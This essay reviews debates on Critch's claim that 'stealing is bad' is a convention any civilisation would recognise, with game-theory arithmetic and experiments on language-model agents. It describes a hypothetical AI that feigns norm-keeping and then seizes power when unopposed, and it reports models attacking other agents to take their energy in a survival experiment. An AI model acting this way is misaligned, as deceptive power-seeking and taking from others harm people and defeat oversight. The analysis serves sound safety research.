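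In the second step, Critch argues that the case for "stealing is good" is hard to make. Every part of a civilisation with this norm would have to devote a lot of its resources to guarding its inputs from every other part, and long-term plans would suffer, much as investment did under "the intruder takes it". He can think of exceptions, such as a civilisation with no local planning at all, but considers them contrived.

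Critch anticipates the objection that his definition of stealing already contains the conclusion. He largely accepts this, because he wants the starting argument to be too simple to miss, and says the interesting part comes later. However, the definition may be too weak to support respect for boundaries. It deliberately excludes stable predation and parasitism, because everyone involved knows what to expect. By the same reasoning, an intruder in a population that reliably follows "the intruder takes it" does not steal. "Stealing is bad" then amounts to a rule that agents should keep their existing convention, whichever it is. To choose between conventions, Critch needs the separate argument that secure possession lets civilisations build more.

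Third, Critch claims that other minds will easily notice how much simpler the case against stealing is. Wei Dai doubted that all of them would consider the question. If a civilisation consisted of countless agents aligned to one central superintelligence, taking resources from another agent might never arise as a moral issue. Critch replied that the shared question is part of the thought experiment, not an assumption about real agents. This is a fair defence of the definition, but in practice strangers may have to guess which question to coordinate on and how to answer it.

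Critch finds the fourth step most interesting. Once respondents see that one answer is a little more obvious than the other, they expect each other to choose it, which reinforces it, as happens with the Eiffel Tower. This still depends on shared background. One reader asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro where to meet in Paris, and it chose the Eiffel Tower when asked in English but the square in front of Notre-Dame when asked in French. This single informal trial suggests that even copies of one AI model could fail to meet if their users spoke different languages. Critch hopes that a question put to the whole cosmos would reduce the influence of such local habits.

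Simple reasons can also mislead, according to the essay. Suppose 10% of the population answers "good" for a simple reason, 20% answers "bad" for a simple reason, and 70% answers "good" for a reason too complicated for humans to follow. If the larger group's reasoning prevails, the right answer is "good", but a human who can follow only the simple reasons would guess "bad".

In the fifth step, Critch concludes that "stealing is bad" is the cosmic Schelling answer. This conclusion depends on who belongs to the population and how much each member counts. One commenter thought weighting by resources would give more influence to bacteria and to lone powers that have consumed their home planets. Critch suggests finding a fair population by choosing a broad mix of minds, averaging the mixes those minds would choose, and repeating the process. He thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad"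 would win at every stage for anyone who chooses the first mix even-handedly.

Another commenter worried that the averaging would eventually favour minds that count only themselves. Critch replied that civilisations do better when their members value one another's work. That may well be true, but it doesn't fix the averaging. A mind that counts only itself keeps all its weight in every round and gains more from any mind that counts it. If every other mind gave it even a little weight, it would eventually hold nearly all the weight, however badly its civilisation did.

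### Stealing from outsiders

One commenter accepted that "bad" is the answer to Critch's question but thought the question unnatural because it combines two things. The commenter argued that splitting it would produce much more natural agreement that stealing from the in-group is bad and stealing from the out-group is good. Many human societies have behaved as if they believed both.

Critch replies by appealing to scale invariance. Two groups are also members of a larger system, which can flourish through trade or perish through internal strife, so theft between them is theft within that larger system. He thinks a civilisation that robs outsiders could recognise this, even if it kept robbing them. He grants that some human groups would answer as the commenter suggests. He also suspects that the cosmic answer to which group it is *better* to steal from might be the out-group, though he is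 unsure because such thefts might start wars.

This answer works well for groups that already depend on one another, but it explains less well how they came to do so. In *How does The Circle grow, exactly?*, the forum writer Ray Arnold discusses his earlier suggestion that a norm against robbing outsiders had allowed people to gain from trade. A commenter he quotes thinks there was never such a taboo, and that empires stopped robbing outsiders only after forcing them to become insiders. The government in Paris, for example, made the French countryside speak Parisian French before Parisians accepted its people as their own. The commenter also argues that the gains from trade came first, since Western powers profited from trade with Japan under treaties they had imposed by force. Arnold thought the norm had probably spread gradually over thousands of years, but felt that the commenter had found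 something wrong with his story.

If the commenter is right, larger and larger groups can forbid theft among their members, as scale invariance would predict, while still growing by breaking down other groups' boundaries. A successful civilisation might then find "absorb outsiders, then stop robbing them" as obvious as "do not rob outsiders". Critch would apply the same argument one level up and call the conquest bad there. But the argument works at that level only if the conqueror and its victims already belong to a larger system that the conquest would harm, or could see that they would gain from forming one.

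Civilisations that can never affect one another don't belong to such a system. Another commenter on Critch's essay doubted that he had given any reason to prefer "bad" to "good" in that case, but hoped that civilisations would extend the norms they had learned from neighbours they could meet. Critch expects a better notion of causation, based on computation, to eventually remove the need to treat the case separately. The commenter then asked whether anything selects for that among civilisations that survive and grow. AI agents that share networks and markets are a much easier case, because theft among them would damage a system they all use.

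## Would powerful AI agents follow the norm?

An agent can see that theft would damage a system it depends on and still steal. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* therefore separates recognising a norm from endorsing it and from adhering to it. An agent recognises a norm if it can tell that others would converge on it, endorses the norm if it calls it good, and adheres to the norm if it makes a real effort to keep it. Critch recalls communities where anyone trying to match the common answer would have said that premarital sex is bad, even though most people were having it.

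The five-step argument about stealing concerns only whether agents would recognize the norm. By Critch's account, "X is good" could be the cosmic Schelling answer even if 1% of the population kept to it somewhat and the other 99% had no norm about X. He also does not expect recognition to make AI safe. In *Acausal normalcy* he strongly suspected that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms, and in the 2026 essay he repeats that shared morality "won't necessarily control AIs". He does think that agents with almost any goal have practical reasons to keep simple norms, because doing so makes them easier to trust, brings them more partners, and helps them avoid permanent hostility. Whether those reasons are enough depends on what an agent could gain by breaking the norm, and therefore on how strong it is.

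### When the intruder is stronger

In the Hawk–Dove game, with a prize worth 2 and an injury worth −6, "the possessor keeps it" was stable because the two animals were evenly matched. If the intruder instead wins a fight with probability *p*, fighting a possessor that will defend gives it an average of 2*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 6, while retreating gives it 0. The intruder therefore does better by fighting when *p* exceeds 75%.

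If the intruder is sure to fight, defending gives the possessor 2(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 2 − 8*p*, which is worse than giving way once *p* exceeds 25%. Between 25% and 75%, either convention can hold, and who gives way depends on what the animals expect of each other. Above 75%, only "the intruder takes it" can hold. The possessor knows that the intruder would fight, so it gives up the prize, even if both animals recognize "the possessor keeps it" as the more obvious rule.

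An intruder gains by fighting if its chance of winning is above *C*/(*V* + *C*), where *V* is the value of the prize and *C* is the loss from an injury. This threshold falls as the prize grows or the loss shrinks. The main advantage of secure possession was that the possessor could invest in the prize, but if that investment raises the prize from 2 to 4, the threshold drops to 60%. A software agent that can restore itself from a backup might lose only 0.5 in a failed attack. With a prize of 2, it would gain by fighting at any chance of winning above 20%.

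Third parties can restore the norm by punishing intruders. But because a weak possessor gives way without a fight, the punishment has to outweigh the full value of what the intruder takes. Punishment won't deter an intruder that is stronger than all its possible punishers combined.

One sceptic on the forum applies this reasoning to people and AI, arguing that boundaries hold among people because nobody can break through one without the victim doing serious damage in return, and that this will matter much less once AI can replace humans at every job. The critical review under *Acausal normalcy* similarly argues that the usual reason to be nice to others, that they will then be nice to you, is less compelling to an agent with little to fear. The reviewer also doubts that humans would count among the relevant "others", because they may not be advanced enough or because their treatment of animals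 may already have made them defectors whom others may defect against.

A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* raised a question similar to Ray Arnold's about who should benefit from a norm against theft. The commenter thought that coordination norms obviously make sense between things within a few orders of magnitude of each other in power, but wanted a better reason to extend them to grass. Critch agreed that the norm protects grass less than it protects humans, but warned against rounding small values down to zero. On this view, the norm still covers the weak, but their interests may count for very little. If a superintelligence valued human boundaries as little as people value those of grass, it would put almost any other use for the land ahead of respecting them.

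### Insurance against becoming powerless

One commenter proposed that the cosmic Schelling answer would approve of exploiting sentient beings that have no effective power. Critch replied that he guessed it would not, because sentient beings would want "some kind of cosmic insurance contract" in case they become powerless themselves. He was less sure of this than of "stealing is bad", and he only hoped that many civilisations keep to it.

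Suppose an agent loses 1 unit by sparing weaker beings and would lose 100 units if it were exploited later. If it has a 5% chance of losing its power, and sparing others now would raise its chance of being spared in that case by 50 percentage points, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 units, which is more than the 1 unit it gives up. At a 1% chance of losing power, the expected benefit is only 0.5 units, so sparing others is no longer worthwhile as insurance. The argument should therefore appeal most to AI systems that expect stronger successors or rivals, and least to one that already dominates everyone else, even though that is the system others most need protection from.

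The insurance also works only if a stronger party knows how the agent behaved and cares. Critch suggested that this party could be outsiders watching Earth, if it is inside a simulation or some other artificial world, or aliens who one day meet Earth's civilisation and judge it by how it treated the weak. He rightly added that a norm can be widely recognised without being widely enforced, but recognition alone does not protect anyone. The commenter answered that any outsiders evidently don't care enough to intervene now, and that the first powerful aliens we meet will probably be unusually expansionist.

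### Wei Dai's coding agents

Wei Dai objects by pointing out that programmers constantly stop AI agents that are going in a wrong direction and reclaim their resources, and that the agents do the same to their sub-agents. Wei Dai then imagines a civilisation in which agents aligned to one superintelligence treat each other the same way, and which has taken over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat of conquest. If this civilisation ever considered whether stealing is good, it might conclude that it is, because asking for permission and waiting for it often wastes resources.

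Wei Dai concluded that the norm against stealing depends on two facts about humans. People have no technology for aligning others with themselves, so their values differ and they have reasons to steal. They also gain a limited amount from taking things by force, because they can't create an aligned agent to make full use of what they took.

Critch answered by asking where the agent's boundary lies. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and a user could step in after any of them. Critch thought that if the user takes the result away after more than half of the tokens, it is strange to call the coding agent an agent in its own right, and the boundary belongs around the larger system. He pointed out that an AI company's server constantly streams tokens from a model to customers, and nobody calls that stealing. He was curious why a user might step in only rarely.

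Starting a new agent from a known good state is sometimes more efficient than helping one that has gone off the rails, but Wei Dai doubted that it mattered how often. With more advanced agents it might almost never be more efficient, and such a civilisation might then seldom use the concept of "stealing". Either way, he thought the idea that stealing is bad would stand out only because of particular features of humans and their civilisation.

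Wei Dai seems to have the stronger argument here. A coding agent may produce thousands of tokens before anyone stops it, so by Critch's test it could well be a separate agent, yet people stop it without asking for its consent. Other commenters offered stronger defences of this practice. One argued that stopping an agent destroys little because the underlying model survives, and that if each agent needed years of practice, people would give a failing one a new task instead of stopping it. Another noted that today's agents have no resource boundaries or rights, so reclaiming their resources doesn't disrupt anything they could count on and isn't stealing as Critch defines it. Critch called this an important point. But a superintelligence that kept backups of people, or had never let them count on keeping anything, could defend its treatment of them with the same two arguments.

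### Respect as a tactic or as a value

An agent might respect boundaries only because doing so benefits it, or because it cares about them. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the view that only hard power and ethics give an agent reason to respect a boundary. He takes this view from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. Yudkowsky's imagined paperclip-making AI, Clippy, would have all the power and no ethics. An agent that is "nice" in Carlsmith's sense gives some intrinsic weight to what others want. It would leave a civilisation of peaceful paperclip-makers mostly alone, even if it could take their factories and had better uses for them.

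Carlsmith says he is not claiming that many kinds of agents would converge on this ethic. He notes that its practical benefits often depend on the parties having roughly comparable power. But he does not dismiss those benefits for AI, because there may be crucial stages on the way to very advanced AI when humans and AI systems are close enough in power for cooperation to be worthwhile.

The two kinds of respect lead to different behavior when an agent can get away with a violation. Consider the repeated game in which an agent that violates a boundary gains 1 point immediately but, if others find out, loses 1 point in every later round. With ten rounds still to come, an agent that respects boundaries only as a tactic will violate one whenever its chance of being caught is below 10%. In the final round, it will do so whatever the chance of being caught. An agent that values boundaries will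 respect them in both cases, even though it could gain by violating them.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought that an AI could be highly capable and still have stable preferences about respecting norms, as many humans do. But the commenter worried that such an AI might lose out in the long run to a "pure consequentialist", an AI that cares only about the state of the universe in the distant future. A pure consequentialist can cultivate the same reputation for keeping norms, then seize power when nobody can stop it. It may also need allies less than a human would, because it can copy itself, perhaps onto chips taken from its rivals. A human has to win allies by being cooperative or charismatic or by sharing the gains. The commenter considered this dynamic important but was not sure how decisive it would be.

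Agents could tell the two kinds apart if they could read one another's source code, and respect for boundaries would then help an agent find partners. But an agent would have difficulty proving that the code it hands over is the code it runs. Another commenter suggested that two AIs could jointly build a third to carry out their deal, and take turns transferring small amounts of their resources to it. This might work between agents that each have something the other needs, but it gives a much stronger agent no reason to make a deal.

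Even if agents sincerely respect each other's boundaries, that doesn't settle who gets the resources outside them. Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who love paperclips. They grow rich through honest trade and end up turning most of the galaxies within reach into paperclips, while everyone else keeps a large and secure backyard. He would consider this a catastrophic waste, but very different from murder or theft.

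### Boundaries as a safety specification

Davidad proposed a way to use boundaries that doesn't require AI systems to adopt the norm or to value humans as ends in themselves. In statements collected in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he argues that humans cannot be full parties to a deal in which superintelligences merge their values. He would instead keep the superintelligence in a box and extract only plans for limited tasks over limited periods. Before anyone used a plan, a formal check would have to verify that it met safety criteria, including that it not violate the natural boundaries of humans.

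Such a specification would be much narrower than a full account of human values. It would aim to prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, but not from cancer, which develops inside a person's boundary. One critic thought it required too little, because an AI could respect people's boundaries and still let them die. The AI could run the whole economy until people had lost the ability to do so themselves, then stop maintaining the systems that keep them alive. The compiler of the posts replied that withdrawing this support would be theft if the AI had promised it. That answer works only if the specification also covers promises, and it doesn't address people who became dependent without a promise.

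By January 2026, davidad had become more hopeful about the AI systems themselves. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he and Vals discuss his expectation that independent minds will discover and broadly agree on principles that include non-coercion. Like Critch, he appeals to a Schelling point among civilisations that cannot reach one another. He reasons that because they can't invade one another, any policy they share must benefit them all. But an AI on Earth can reach the people around it, so this reason for ruling out coercion does not apply to it directly.

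Davidad also thinks it matters a great deal that today's leading models learned from human literature before they began to optimise for goals. He contrasts them with AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned from scratch and that he considers a cold, amoral optimiser. If AI systems respect boundaries because they learned from human writing, that is encouraging for safety but weak evidence that minds with nothing in common would arrive at the same norm. A commenter called the theory a "promissory note" and asked whether AI development is on track to produce systems that want to join such a coalition.

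### Experiments on language-model agents

None of the experiments described here tests whether AI agents converge on respect for boundaries, but some test abilities the agents would need to do so, and one gives agents the chance to take from each other.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, studied agents that must coordinate with unfamiliar partners. In one of their games, the first agent sees a cat or a dog and the second has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The first agent can signal without losing points by switching on a light, but the two have no agreed code. It can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that its partner sees the animal, which guarantees the pair a total of 5 points. That is the best choice for strangers, yet pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average.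 In one failed round, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean a cat and GPT-5.2 read it as a dog, and each treated its own interpretation as the natural one.

Knowing more about the partner did not help. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that it was playing with a copy of itself, the share of cases in which it removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%. Two much smaller models had found the safe strategy without help, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of nine coordination tasks.

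These results give reason to doubt the step in Critch's argument where agents notice that one answer is more obvious and expect others to notice it too, because the models found an answer obvious but were wrong about what their partners would do. Critch could fairly reply that a light has no natural meaning, whereas boundaries matter to anything with an inside. Hayler and colleagues also found that agents consistently chose the safe option in this game once they all had the same written principles of coordination. This is a promising way to get AI agents to cooperate, but it requires a shared text, which the strangers in Critch's argument don't have.

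Copies of a single model can do better in some games. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) compares their scores in one-shot games with a baseline from equilibrium play. Several models beat the baseline in most two-player games, especially when they had to choose the same action. Open-weight models fell below it in games that reward players for choosing different actions. Hawk–Dove, the kind of game that matters most here, is one of these because one side has to give way.

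The closest thing to a boundary convention appears in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026). Two players sit at different places on a 9 × 9 board, and each separately assigns every disk to one of them. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. A simple cooperative strategy is to give each disk to the closer player. The researchers paired the choices of two open-weight models with choices students had made in an earlier study. The larger model, GPT-oss-120B, behaved much like a cooperative player. With a plain prompt, it averaged 28.5 points and its human partners averaged 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also averaged 28.5, but its partners averaged only 18.8. More reasoning did not improve the results.

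So at least one model can follow a convention about who gets what without discussing it. But nobody owns the disks at the start, and a player who claims one against the other's wishes always ends up worse off. The game therefore provides little evidence about how an agent would behave if it were strong enough to take what it wants.

Simulations with shared resources are less encouraging. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language-model agents harvest a common resource and can punish one another. The main experiment had ten runs per condition and stopped at 50 rounds, because most populations in preliminary runs had collapsed within roughly that time. In the harsh environment, most models' populations collapsed early whether the agents were prompted to be altruistic or selfish. The agents overused the common resource; they did not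 steal from one another.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, made theft possible. They placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to get more from their surroundings. Every step used some energy, and an agent that ran out died. Each agent could share its energy or attack the other, killing it and taking its energy. The prompt did not tell the agents to survive. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%, while the other five models never did. One attacker first told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

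When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. The percentages and their spread are consistent with only six trials per condition, and all eight models are now old, so the exact rates mean little. Still, the models behaved very differently in the same situation, which suggests they had not all settled on one norm. The design also can't distinguish disregard for boundaries from a belief that an emergency excuses theft, and that belief is compatible with "stealing is bad" in Critch's sense. A direct test would give agents built on different models private stores that others could raid. There would be no emergency, no way to communicate and no instructions about ownership. The test would vary the raider's strength to see whether agents still left one another's stores alone when raiding would benefit them.
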